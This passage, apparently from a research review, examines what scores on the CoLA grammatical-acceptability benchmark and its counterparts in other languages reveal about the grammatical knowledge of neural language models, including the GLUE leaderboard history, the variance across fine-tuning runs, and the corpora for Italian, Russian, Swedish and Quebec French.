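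This is a good argument, but the same experiment gives some support to the other side. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training sentences, apart from a small dip between 1,000 and 3,000, and had not leveled off by the end. At that rate, going from 300 sentences to 8,551 improves the scores about three times as much as going from 100 to 300. Warstadt and colleagues themselves expect that ten times more data might help a lot. If the labels only showed the classifier which distinction to use, we would expect the curve to flatten sooner, although a classifier may need many examples to find a complicated distinction in the encoder's output.

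Later experiments with stronger networks show both effects. The 2020 paper *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on only 16 acceptable and 16 unacceptable CoLA sentences. The network reached an average MCC of 0.339, against 0.626 with the full training set. Thirty-two sentences can't have taught it much English, so most of that 0.339 must draw on pretraining. But the result depended heavily on which 32 sentences were used (standard deviation 0.143), and raising the score to 0.626 took far more labels.

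Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on different amounts of CoLA. The model scored 0.427 with 1,000 sentences, 0.467 with 2,500, 0.569 with 7,000 and 0.576 with the full set. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to detect sentences in which two neighboring words had been swapped. The probe's accuracy on BERT's last layer was 83.2% before fine-tuning, about 88.1% after fine-tuning on 1,000 CoLA sentences, and about 89.5% after the full set.

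The first 1,000 labels brought most of the improvement in detecting swapped words. The rest raised the CoLA score by another 0.15 but barely changed the probe's accuracy. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't explain this pattern. The later labels may teach finer points that a test with swapped words can't detect, such as which verbs allow which objects, or they may teach patterns specific to CoLA's sources.

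Fast learning also doesn't prove that the encoder knows grammar. A classifier that learns from a few examples must be using a cue that is easy to read from the encoder, but that cue may not be a rule of grammar. This encoder learned to spot shuffled sentences, so 300 labels might teach the classifier little more than to reject sentences that look shuffled. That would catch some of CoLA's unacceptable sentences but miss the subtler ones.

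A good score on a frozen encoder also does not show by itself that pretraining was responsible. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) notes that several studies got surprisingly strong results from LSTM encoders with random, untrained weights. Warstadt and colleagues' results include no encoder of that kind. Their nearest comparison is the encoder trained only on CoLA, which also used ELMo-style vectors. Training the encoder on real and fake sentences instead raised the score by 0.063 in-domain and 0.126 out-of-domain. Pretraining thus seems to have helped most on unfamiliar publications, as one would expect if it supplied the classifier's more general abilities.

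### Five contrasts tested separately

An overall score can't show which contrasts a classifier has learned, so Warstadt and colleagues also wrote five test sets, each about a single contrast. They kept the sentences short and expected most people to get every one right:

- Word order: "Bo read the book" against "\*Bo the book read" and three other wrong orders.
- Wh-extraction: "What did John fry?" against "\*What did John fry the potato?", where "what" has no gap left to fill.
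- The causative alternation: "Kelly popped the bubble" and "The bubble popped" are both fine, but "Kelly blew the bubble" has no counterpart "\*The bubble blew".
- Subject-verb agreement: "My friend has to go" against "\*My friend have to go".
- Reflexives: "I amused myself" against "\*I amused yourself".

They tested the language model, with its cut-off from CoLA, and four classifiers trained on CoLA. The MCCs were:

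| Model | Word order | Wh-extraction | Causative | Agreement | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model, Min-1 | 0.801 | 0.601 | 0.270 | 0.599 | 0.152 |
| Encoder trained only on CoLA, ELMo-style | 0.637 | 0.102 | 0.633 | 0.128 | 0.075 |
| Frozen encoder, fixed vectors | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.463 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Frozen encoder, GloVe | 0.988 | 0.059 | 0.614 | 0.277 | 0.150 |
| Frozen encoder, ELMo-style | 0.650 | 0.000 | 0.449 | 0.302 | −0.020 |

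The causative alternation gives the clearest evidence that the classifiers learned some contrasts from the labels. All four trained classifiers beat the language model on it, and the best was the one whose encoder learned from CoLA alone. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that CoLA's many labeled argument alternations may explain the advantage. Levin's book discusses this alternation, so some of the test verbs may well appear in labeled training sentences. If so, part of the score would reflect facts about those particular verbs that the classifier had seen in training.

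The language model scores far higher than any trained classifier on wh-extraction (0.601 against at most 0.184) and agreement (0.599 against at most 0.302). This is odd because the classifier with the best overall score takes its word vectors from the internal states of that same language model. The language model's probabilities distinguish "My friend has to go" from "\*My friend have to go" fairly well, but the classifier built on its states does so poorly, and on wh-extraction that classifier does no better than chance.

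Training a classifier can add knowledge of grammar, but it can also leave knowledge in the encoder unused. Linzen and colleagues had found in 2016 that LSTMs can easily identify agreement errors, so the poor results on agreement surprised Warstadt and colleagues. They suspect that CoLA has too few examples of such errors, so training on it does little to make a classifier use whatever information about agreement the encoder provides.

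The frozen encoder may also be a cause, along with the labels. It learned to spot fakes and may have discarded details it didn't need for that task. Warstadt and colleagues didn't report results on these five sets for the real/fake classifiers without CoLA training, so the damage could have come at either stage. The Min-1 measure also suits these contrasts because it is designed to detect a single word that is surprising in its context, as in "\*What did John fry the potato?" and "\*My friend have to go".

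The evidence supports only part of the inflation argument. The classifiers do have an advantage on familiar publications, and they probably learned about verbs from the labels. But the real/fake classifier with ELMo-style vectors reached more than three quarters of the best in-domain score without any CoLA labels, so most of that score doesn't seem to depend on them. On agreement and wh-extraction, the trained classifier's score understates what the language model had learned. A CoLA score can therefore overstate or understate what a network had learned before it was trained on the labels.

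### Supervised success and the poverty of the stimulus

Linguists particularly care where the knowledge came from because of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued in 1965 that children learn more grammar than the speech they hear could teach them, so they must be born with some knowledge of what human languages are like. In the version given by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, the limited and noisy speech a child hears is compatible with most of the many generalizations the child could make, yet children reliably end up with the right one. On this account, children must have built-in biases specific to language, because it isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do that.

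Linguists call information that a sentence is bad "negative evidence", and the argument depends largely on the assumption that children get little or no direct evidence of this kind. Parents don't explain that "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is impossible, but children learn that it is.

If the argument is right, a neural network that starts with no knowledge of syntax and gets no more data than a child should fail to judge sentences as well as people do. Warstadt and colleagues say that the success of such a network would be clear evidence limiting the range of phenomena the argument can cover. But they stress that the success of a classifier like theirs could not refute the argument, because such classifiers learn from unacceptable examples, which play no apparent role in how children learn a language. CoLA's training set contains roughly 2,500 sentences marked as unacceptable,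 and even a classifier trained on 300 sentences gets dozens of them.

The real/fake task arguably raises the same problem. It needs no human judgments, but it trains the encoder on millions of bad strings labeled as fake, and children get no such labels. The language model is closer to a child's situation because it learns only from ordinary text, though it still needs labels to set its cut-off. Warstadt and colleagues therefore call for more work on unsupervised methods.

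CoLA also leaves out part of what speakers know. In "Bo is easy to please", Bo is the one being pleased, whereas in "Bo is eager to please", Bo does the pleasing. English speakers can tell the difference, but both sentences are acceptable, so a network could label them correctly without distinguishing their meanings.

The low scores of 2018 don't support Chomsky's argument either. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) describes BERT-style networks pretrained on the British National Corpus, the same text that the LSTM language model learned from. After fine-tuning on CoLA, they reached MCCs between 0.57 and 0.60 on its development sentences, so the earlier networks evidently did badly for reasons other than a shortage of text. The newer networks still relied on CoLA's labels and went through the corpus about a thousand times in pretraining, so they don't learn much like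 a child either.

Researchers have since run tests that require no training on acceptability labels, such as BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Many entries in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what people encounter, came close to human scores on BLiMP. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes these scores to genuine grammatical generalizations.

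Yang and colleagues tested the argument more directly. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words and evaluated them on minimal pairs for four phenomena that linguists often cite as cases of the poverty of the stimulus. The smaller training sets were mostly transcribed speech. One of the phenomena is the contraction of "want to". English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "\*Who do you wanna laugh?", and children know this by about age four.

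Neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words, but as the amount of text grew, they learned less efficiently than children do. Yang and colleagues also built three kinds of learning bias into the models, two of them specific to language. The biases improved the models' syntax overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that such generalizations are possible without innate syntax, but that learning as efficiently as a child requires some bias other than the three they tried.

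## BERT and its successors approach the human score

In 2018, Warstadt and colleagues' best network reached at most half the human score on CoLA. BERT closed most of the gap within months, and by late 2019 the leading models had passed the score that Nangia and Bowman measured for crowdworkers. Most of these scores come from a competition in which CoLA was one of nine tests.

### CoLA joins GLUE

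*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark designed to reward models that carry knowledge of language from one task to another. The team, which included two of CoLA's three creators, built it from existing datasets. CoLA is the only task that involves judging whether a sentence is possible English. The others include deciding whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another.

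The GLUE website ranks models by their average over the nine tasks. It multiplies scores by 100, so an MCC of 0.664 appears there as 66.4. GLUE also gives a single score for CoLA's two test sets combined, so a leaderboard score can't show how much worse a model does on sentences from unfamiliar publications.

CoLA was hard for the first models on GLUE. Wang, Singh and colleagues froze five ready-made sentence encoders, trained only a classifier on top, and got MCCs between 0 and 0.077. A BiLSTM trained on CoLA reached 0.157. Using word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model, raised the same network's score to 0.350, so pretraining accounted for more than half of the best score.

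### The climb past the crowdworkers

The table lists CoLA scores from those baselines through the January 2022 leaderboard. Some of these models did not hold the CoLA record at the time.

| Date | Model or judges | CoLA test MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best GLUE baseline (BiLSTM with ELMo) | 0.350 |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 0.605 |
| January 2019 | MT-DNN | 0.625 |
| May 2019 | BigBird, a version of MT-DNN | 0.654 |
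| 2019 | Crowdworkers, majority vote | 0.664 |
| October 2019 | MT-DNN ensemble | 0.684 |
| January 2022 | T5 | 0.716 |
| January 2022 | ERNIE | 0.755 |

MT-DNN is a BERT encoder trained on all the GLUE tasks together. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) reports that the model beat BERT-large on every task except CoLA, and attributes the exception to CoLA's small training set and unusual task. MT-DNN overtook BERT on CoLA only after further fine-tuning on CoLA itself.

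BigBird led the GLUE leaderboard on May 24, 2019, with a CoLA score just below the crowdworkers'. *XLNet* (2019) lists a CoLA score of 0.684 on the October 28 leaderboard for an MT-DNN ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. Models therefore probably passed the human score between those dates.

The average score over all nine GLUE tasks passed the human average at about the same time. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, report a best average of 88.4 in early July, against 87.1 for people. Later that month, *RoBERTa* (2019) reported the highest average so far, using ensembles of five to seven models per task. Whether models outscore people depends partly on how the scores are averaged. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated a later leaderboard on which people ranked 16th, and found that they ranked first under a geometric or harmonic mean.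 The choice of average does not affect the comparison on CoLA alone.

By January 1, 2022, all nine of the leading models that Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) list in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* were above the crowdworkers on CoLA, with MCCs from 0.715 to 0.755. Their own model, Vega v1, had the best GLUE average and scored 0.738 on CoLA. They used a special procedure for CoLA, because its training and test sentences differ:

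1. They fine-tuned the model on CoLA's training set.
2. They collected outside sentences similar to CoLA's, had the model label them, and trained it further on the result.
3. They had the model guess labels for CoLA's test sentences.
4. They trained it on the training set plus the test sentences with their guessed labels, then repeated the last two steps until the model settled.

The model trained on the test sentences, though without their true labels, so its score doesn't measure how well it would classify sentences from a publication that wasn't in its training data.

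Because so little room for improvement remained, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress. Its successor, SuperGLUE, kept only GLUE's two hardest tasks, which did not include CoLA. Researchers still use CoLA to compare ways of fine-tuning, such as *ElaLoRA* (2025), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

### Twenty runs of the same model

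A single leaderboard score doesn't show how much luck is involved in fine-tuning. Warstadt and Bowman trained acceptability classifiers on three encoders: BERT-large, OpenAI's first GPT and the best frozen encoder from the original CoLA experiments. They ran each one 20 times with the same settings and different random starts. These are the test results:

| Encoder | Mean MCC | Standard deviation | Best run | Majority vote of the runs |
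|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoLA encoder, frozen | 0.320 | 0.007 | 0.330 | 0.320 |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 0.528 | 0.023 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.582 | 0.032 | 0.622 | 0.601 |

Five of BERT's 20 runs failed, with an MCC of 0, and Warstadt and Bowman left them out of its mean. Including them would lower the mean to 0.437, well below GPT's. If the scores of the successful runs are roughly normally distributed, a random GPT run would outscore a random BERT run, counting the failed ones, about three times in ten.

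All 20 BERT runs began with the same pretrained weights, so the failures must come from fine-tuning rather than from a lack of grammatical knowledge in the pretrained network. The best run's score overstates that knowledge, because part of its lead over the average is luck.

### Easy and hard constructions

Warstadt and Bowman used construction labels that one of them had added to the 1,043 development sentences to find out which kinds of sentences the classifiers got wrong. Their main analysis covers 13 of the 15 broad classes, leaving out imperatives and a class for types of error. They calculated the MCC for each class on the sentences that contain it.

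All three models did best on simple sentences such as "Bo ate an apple". They scored close to their overall average on sentences with unusual argument structure, including passives and sentences like "I baked Bo a cake". Embedded questions ("I know who you are") and relative clauses ("Bo saw the guy who left") were harder for them than other embedded clauses ("I think Bo's crazy").

Questions were hard for every model. In "What do you think I ate?", the question word is the object of the verb at the other end of the sentence, and Warstadt and Bowman suspect that the models have trouble linking the two. BERT and GPT were still much better than the older encoder on sentences with such links. Their lead was especially large on reflexives, as in "Bo tries to love himself", and on displaced phrases, as in "Bo practiced on the train an important presentation". It mostly disappeared on sentences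 with optional modifiers, such as "Sue exercises in the morning".

The networks' design may explain this pattern. BERT and GPT are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to connect words directly, however far apart they are. An LSTM has to carry information about an early word through every word between it and a later one.

BERT's and GPT's scores also fell steadily as sentences got longer, except among sentences of one to three words, which may contain too little information to judge, and among the very longest, where BERT's score rose slightly. Questions and embedded clauses tend to make sentences longer, so length may explain some of the difficulty of those constructions.

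Warstadt and Bowman caution that a failure does not necessarily come from the encoder, and the same caution applies to successes. BERT's good results on argument structure may reflect what it learned from CoLA's many labeled examples as well as what it learned in pretraining.

The classes also overlap. Of the 105 pairs, six have a correlation of at least 0.2, and the highest is 0.406, between the two classes for argument structure. Some overlaps follow from the definitions, some from English grammar, as when a question like "Who are you?" puts an auxiliary before its subject, and some from the particular publications in CoLA. A low score on one class may therefore be due to another class that often occurs with it.

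The labels also don't show what is wrong with a sentence. "\*Which hat did Mike quip that she never wore?" is labeled as having a time expression because it contains "never", but its problem is that "which hat" has moved out of the clause after "quip". A classifier that accepts this sentence loses points on time expressions even if it handles them perfectly. Warstadt and Bowman call their results purely correlational and recommend controlled experiments that change one thing at a time.

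### Shuffled words

A classifier could score well by relying on cues that have little to do with grammar. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether word order affects the predictions of models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. They used the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT. For each task, they kept only development-set examples that the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same.

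After shuffling, the models kept between 76% and 89% of their answers on the five other yes-or-no tasks, but 50.7% on CoLA. The CoLA result is close to ideal, although it looks like guessing. Half of the original sentences were unacceptable, and shuffling normally leaves them unacceptable. It also makes nearly all of the acceptable half unacceptable. A classifier that rejects every shuffled sentence therefore keeps exactly half of its answers. The models were also confident, giving their chosen answer an average probability of 0.95.

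Pham and colleagues turn the share of answers kept, p, into a sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

A score of 0 means that shuffling the words changes none of the answers, and a score of 1 means that only half of the answers stay the same. CoLA scores 0.99, while the other five tasks score from 0.21 to 0.49. CoLA classifiers evidently don't just react to particular words, which fits the near-zero scores on CoLA of models that ignore word order.

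But a model needs very little knowledge of grammar to reject shuffled sentences, which are much easier to spot than the sentences linguists mark as unacceptable. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognize ordinary sentences in which two random words had been swapped, and it was right about 95% of the time. On CoLA's development set, where accepting every sentence would give 69%, the same kind of model was right 82.6% of the time.

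A classifier might also reject shuffled sentences because neighboring words look odd together, without analyzing the sentence's structure. When Pham and colleagues shuffled sentences in chunks of three words, which kept most neighbors together, the CoLA classifiers still gave the same answer only 56.4% of the time. The classifiers therefore don't need every pair of neighbors to be wrong to change their answers. But shuffling chunks still creates strange combinations where the chunks meet, so odd neighbors remain a possible explanation.

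Swapping two nouns gave a less clear result. Pham and colleagues treat this change as altering the meaning but leaving the syntax correct, yet the CoLA classifiers changed 28% of their answers. The classifiers may be rejecting grammatical sentences because the meaning is implausible. But some swaps make a sentence ungrammatical, for instance when a singular and a plural noun change places and the verb no longer agrees. The overall figure doesn't distinguish these cases.

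Training on word order seems to help on CoLA. Pham and colleagues cite results for StructBERT, whose pretraining includes putting shuffled words and sentences back in order. This raised the CoLA score by 0.049 for the smaller BERT, 0.048 for the larger one and 0.014 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa may have gained less because a better-trained network has already learned most of what this training offers.

### Evidence from attention weights

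Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, examined the network's attention weights instead. The smaller BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which assigns weights that determine how much each token draws on every token in the sentence. The researchers treated each head's weights as a graph, with tokens as points and weights as the strengths of the links between them. At each of a series of cut-offs, they removed the weaker links and recorded features such as the number of links, loops and connected groups that remained. They also measured how closely each head followed simple patterns, such as always attending to the next token.

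They then trained a simple classifier on these features, using CoLA's labels. For comparison, they trained a linear layer on the single summary vector that frozen BERT produces for a sentence, and they also fine-tuned BERT in the usual way:

| Classifier | In-domain development MCC | Out-of-domain development MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, summary vector | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Frozen BERT, attention features | 0.420 | 0.420 |
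| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention features | 0.725 | 0.565 |

Both rows use the same frozen BERT weights, so the higher score in the second row shows that the weights held much of the information about acceptability, but the summary vector used in the first didn't make it easy to use. Even one number per attention head, based on the average strength of the strongest links that connect the whole sentence, gave scores of 0.338 in-domain and 0.372 out-of-domain. A low score from a classifier on a frozen encoder is thus weak evidence that the encoder learned little in pretraining.

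The last two rows are relevant to the argument that training on CoLA inflates scores. Adding attention features to fine-tuned BERT raised the in-domain score by 0.145 but the out-of-domain score by only 0.029. With frozen BERT, the attention features did equally well on both sets. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the attention weights in ways that mainly help with sentences from the publications in the training set.

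Cherniavskii and colleagues also estimated how much different features contributed to the predictions, and found that the number of tokens had an effect. Length doesn't determine whether a sentence is grammatical, so this may be a shortcut. But this finding is about the added classifier, which takes the attention features as its input. It doesn't show that fine-tuned BERT itself relies on length or any of the other features.

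### What it means to beat the human score

Whether models have passed people on CoLA depends on which people they are compared with. ERNIE's 0.755 is above the crowdworkers' 0.664 and between the two published figures for the PhD students' majority vote, 0.713 and 0.761. The crowdworkers' figure is based on only 500 sentences, so its margin of error is about ±0.07. The MT-DNN ensemble's lead of 0.020 over the crowdworkers in October 2019 was well within that margin, but ERNIE's lead of 0.091 is outside it.

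The models were also trained on 8,551 labeled CoLA sentences, while the crowdworkers practiced on only 20. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-large on smaller samples, its MCC fell from 0.605 to 0.576 with 5,000 examples, 0.490 with 1,000 and 0.372 with 500. The crowdworkers had a lifetime of experience with English, but even after pretraining, BERT needed thousands of labels to come close to the human score.

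On the test sentences where all five crowdworkers agreed, Nangia and Bowman found an MCC of 0.692 for BERT and 0.836 for the crowdworkers. The gap was 0.144, up from 0.059 on the full test set. Choosing sentences on which people agree favors people to some extent, but BERT still made many errors on these sentences, and its overall score had made it look closer to human judgment than it was.

A model can score higher than humans on CoLA because the students' majority judgment contradicted about 13% of the labels. Suppose the students agree with the labels on 870 of 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 87%. A model that gets 835 of those 870 right and guesses at random on the other 130 will get about 65 more right. Its accuracy is then 90%, higher than the students', even though it gets 35 sentences wrong that they got right. An accuracy of 90% is roughly what an MCC of 0.755 requires if the model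 accepts about the right share of sentences.

This model gains on the disputed sentences without having learned any special conventions, because the students, by definition, got all of those "wrong". A real model might do better than a coin toss on them by also learning linguists' marking habits. The extra in-domain gain in Cherniavskii and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

Scoring models separately on the disputed sentences would help to tell these cases apart. If a model matched CoLA's labels on clearly more than half of them, it would have learned something that the students' votes don't reflect, which could be a convention of the corpus or could be grammar. For instance, a model that accepts "The horse raced past the barn fell" may have found the structure that most readers miss.

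## Acceptability corpora in other languages and with other kinds of error

CoLA's unacceptable sentences come from linguists, who mostly wrote them to illustrate a point about grammar. Researchers have since built similar corpora for other languages. In some of these corpora, the unacceptable sentences come from language learners, translation software, or good text that was deliberately corrupted. The labels are still "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but a classifier needs different knowledge to predict them correctly.

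### Four sources of bad sentences

Here is one unacceptable sentence of each kind:

- A linguist's example, from the Italian corpus ItaCoLA: "\*Questa donna mi hanno colpito" ("This woman have impressed me").
- A learner's error, from the Swedish corpus DaLAJ: "\*Alla blir busiga med sociala medier", meant as "Everyone is busy with social media".
- Machine output, from the Russian corpus RuCoLA: "\*Ljuk ostanavlivaet udachu ot etogo" ("Luke stops luck from doing this").
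- Automatic corruption, as in the Scandinavian corpus ScaLA. An English equivalent would be "\*The cat slept the on sofa", with two neighboring words swapped.

ItaCoLA is the closest to CoLA. Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, collected almost 10,000 sentences by the same steps. *JCoLA* (2023) does much the same for Japanese, with sentences from textbooks, handbooks and a linguistics journal. The 2,252 judgments from the journal come from 26 papers on Japanese syntax, out of the 133 papers it published over ten years.

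One reason to use learners' writing is that linguists' examples may not resemble the mistakes people actually make. The errors in DaLAJ are wrong word forms and wrong word choices. One learner wrote "busiga" to mean "busy", but "busig" is Swedish for "mischievous". Taken literally, the sentence is odd but arguably possible Swedish, so a classifier has to detect that the writer probably meant something else. CoLA excludes sentences that are unacceptable only under a particular intended meaning.

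Corrupting ordinary sentences takes the least work, because no one has to judge the results. *ScandEval* (2023) describes how a program makes ScaLA's bad sentences from ordinary ones in Danish, Norwegian, Swedish, Icelandic and Faroese by deleting one word or swapping two neighboring words. The program follows some restrictions; for instance, the swapped words must belong to different parts of speech.

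The labels are right only if the original sentence is good and the corrupted one is bad. ScaLA's creator checked the originals only in a random sample of the Danish data. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that in the Icelandic part, some originals contain errors and some corrupted sentences are still grammatical. For example, deleting "apple" from "She bought apple juice" leaves a grammatical sentence.

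Even when the labels are right, a scrambled sentence is usually easier to spot than one a linguist has marked unacceptable, as Pham and colleagues' results in English suggest. *DaLA* (2025) tries to make corrupted Danish sentences more realistic by modeling them on real errors.

### Shares of acceptable sentences

The corpora also differ in how many of their sentences are acceptable. Most of the figures below come from *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), which introduced a corpus of Quebec French and compared it with earlier ones. JCoLA's row leaves out the in-domain test sentences, whose labels are not public.

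| Corpus | Language | Source of the sentences | Sentences | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | English | Linguists | 10,657 | 70.5% |
| ItaCoLA | Italian | Linguists | 9,722 | 84.5% |
| JCoLA | Japanese | Linguists | 8,469 | 82.6% |
| RuCoLA, in-domain | Russian | Linguists and school exams | 9,837 | 74.5% |
| RuCoLA, out-of-domain | Russian | Translation and paraphrase models | 3,608 | 64.6% |
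| DaLAJ | Swedish | Language learners | 9,460 | 50.0% |
| QFrCoLA, main part | French | Quebec's language office | 25,153 | 69.5% |
| QFrCoLA, hold-out | French | Académie française | 2,675 | 53.9% |

Accuracy is useless for comparing corpora because the share of acceptable sentences differs between them. A classifier that accepts every sentence scores about 84% on ItaCoLA and 50% on DaLAJ. Cherniavskii and colleagues trained a linear layer on a frozen multilingual network, XLM-R. It reached 85.4% accuracy on ItaCoLA's development sentences but an MCC of 0, apparently because it accepted all of them.

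An Italian BERT fine-tuned on ItaCoLA classified 86.8% of the test sentences correctly, while a Swedish BERT fine-tuned on DaLAJ classified only 74.2% correctly. But the Swedish model had the higher MCC, 0.500 against 0.382. It beat the strategy of accepting every sentence by 24 percentage points, whereas the Italian model beat it by less than three.

### RuCoLA: linguists' sentences and machine output

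In *RuCoLA*, Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on sentences from publications and tested them on both sentences from publications and machine-generated ones, which allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of error.

Besides linguists' examples, the in-domain part of RuCoLA includes 1,444 sentences from grammar tasks in Russia's national school-leaving exam. Only 36.6% of these are acceptable, so they make up more than a third of the in-domain part's unacceptable sentences. Nearly two thirds of the in-domain sentences come from four works on semantics, on topics such as tense and negation. RuCoLA therefore leans toward semantics, unlike CoLA, which focuses more on syntax.

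For the out-of-domain part, Mikhailov and colleagues had nine models translate sentences into Russian or paraphrase Russian ones. The labels took two steps:

1. Crowdworkers who were native speakers judged whether each sentence was acceptable. The label was the majority vote of three to five of them.
2. Thirty students of linguistics and philology reviewed the sentences that the crowdworkers had rejected. They could overrule the rejection or say what kind of error the sentence contained.

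The researchers sorted the unacceptable sentences in both parts into four categories. Syntax covers errors such as failed agreement, wrong word order and missing words. Morphology covers badly formed words, and semantics covers misused negation and verbs whose meaning clashes with their phrases. Hallucination covers nonsense, pointless repetition, half-finished translation and invented content. It occurs only in the machine-generated part, where it accounts for about 37% of the unacceptable sentences.

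These are the MCCs on the test sentences. The fine-tuned models' scores are averages over ten runs.

| Judge | Publications and exams | Machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| ruRoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RemBERT, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ruBERT, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ruT5, fine-tuned | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| ruGPT-3, string probability with a cut-off | 0.19 | 0.30 |
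| Students | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The three best classifiers do as well on machine-generated sentences as on sentences like those they trained on, or slightly better. This is not evidence of perfect transfer, because the machine-generated sentences seem to be easier. The students scored 0.10 higher on them. The best classifier, ruRoBERTa, did not benefit in the same way. It was 0.04 behind the students on sentences like those it trained on and 0.14 behind on machine-generated ones.

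Mikhailov and colleagues say the students scored higher on the machine-made sentences because generated text is unnatural. The labels may also have helped, because they recorded other speakers' judgments on those sentences and a linguist's on most of the rest.

The share of each kind of sentence that the judges got right shows where the classifiers fall behind:

| Judge | Acceptable | Syntax | Morphology | Semantics | Hallucination |
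|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruRoBERTa | 91.5% | 66.8% | 44.4% | 37.1% | 63.4% |
| ruBERT | 87.7% | 55.2% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 62.6% |
| ruGPT-3 with a cut-off | 36.5% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 77.4% |
| Students | 87.7% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 57.1% | 84.5% |

ruGPT-3 seems to catch the most errors of any model, but it rejects 63.5% of the acceptable sentences too. Since it rejects 63.1% of the semantic errors, it isn't distinguishing them from good sentences at all.

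ruRoBERTa trails people most on morphology, by 37 points. For example, it and the other models tend to miss a misformed comparative that Mikhailov and colleagues translate as "louderer". A shortage of examples may explain this, as it may have for agreement in CoLA. Going by the Russian corpus's published shares, only about 130 of its roughly 7,900 training sentences have a morphological error.

But the number of examples can't fully explain this, because semantic errors make up 40% of the in-domain part's bad sentences and ruRoBERTa catches even fewer of those. The students also miss many of them, which suggests that these contrasts are subtle or that speakers don't share the linguists' judgments.

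The training set contains no hallucinations, yet ruRoBERTa detects them nearly as often as it detects syntactic errors. It must be generalizing from something it learned in pretraining or from other kinds of unacceptable sentences.

A cross-lingual experiment suggests that pretraining matters more. Mikhailov and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual networks on CoLA or ItaCoLA and tested them on Russian. On sentences from Russian publications and exams, the networks did about as badly as a simple word-counting classifier, which scored an MCC of 0.17 after training on RuCoLA. On machine-generated sentences, they did about as well as the same networks trained on Russian sentences.

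If English or Italian labels work as well as Russian ones, the classifier can't be relying on specific Russian contrasts it learned from the labels. The network probably already represents something like how odd a sentence is, and labels in any language teach the classifier to use it. Classifying Russian linguists' examples takes more than this, because a rule of Russian may have no counterpart in English or Italian.

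### QFrCoLA: sentences that break official norms

QFrCoLA takes its sentences from institutions that tell people how to write. Beauchemin and Khoury extracted the main part by hand from 2,667 online articles by the Office québécois de la langue française, the Quebec government's language office. The articles show recommended sentences in green and faulty ones in red, and they used the colors as labels. They took a separate hold-out set from articles by the Académie française, which gives similar advice in France.

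Some of the red sentences would be bad in any corpus, such as "\*Sa maison est neuf", in which the adjective has the wrong gender. Others are sentences that people really say, such as "Sauront-ils rencontrer les besoins de l'enfant ?" ("Will they be able to meet the child's needs?"). The language office objects to this one because "rencontrer" copies the English "meet". Nearly 4,000 sentences, about 16% of the main part, belong to the category for borrowings from English.

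CoLA's creators removed sentences that break prescriptive rules, but QFrCoLA contains many. Beauchemin and Khoury acknowledge that their labels reflect norms rather than speakers' intuitions, but they argue that the corpus resembles an acceptability test because it is similarly hard for models. This is weak evidence, since two tests can be equally hard and still measure different things.

They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, and also tried the attention features that Cherniavskii and colleagues developed. They trained XLM-R on the corpora of all eight languages together. They also tested open large language models with around seven billion parameters, without training them on acceptability labels. "Instruct" marks versions tuned to follow instructions.

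| Model | Test accuracy | Test MCC | Hold-out MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 69.5% | 0 | 0 |
| CamemBERT, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 0.578 | 0.286 |
| CamemBERT, attention features | 82.8% | 0.574 | 0.090 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on eight languages | 69.9% | 0.222 | 0.107 |
| BLOOM | 32.9% | 0.020 | −0.048 |
| BLOOMZ | 61.8% | −0.011 | 0.028 |
| Mistral | 33.5% | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Mistral Instruct | 63.6% | −0.007 | 0.002 |
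| Llama 3.1 | 45.4% | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 48.3% | −0.001 | −0.019 |
| Lucie | 58.2% | −0.008 | −0.018 |
| Lucie Instruct | 38.9% | 0.011 | −0.022 |

The standard deviation of XLM-R's scores over ten runs is 0.240, which is larger than their mean, so some of the runs probably failed outright, as several of BERT's did in English.

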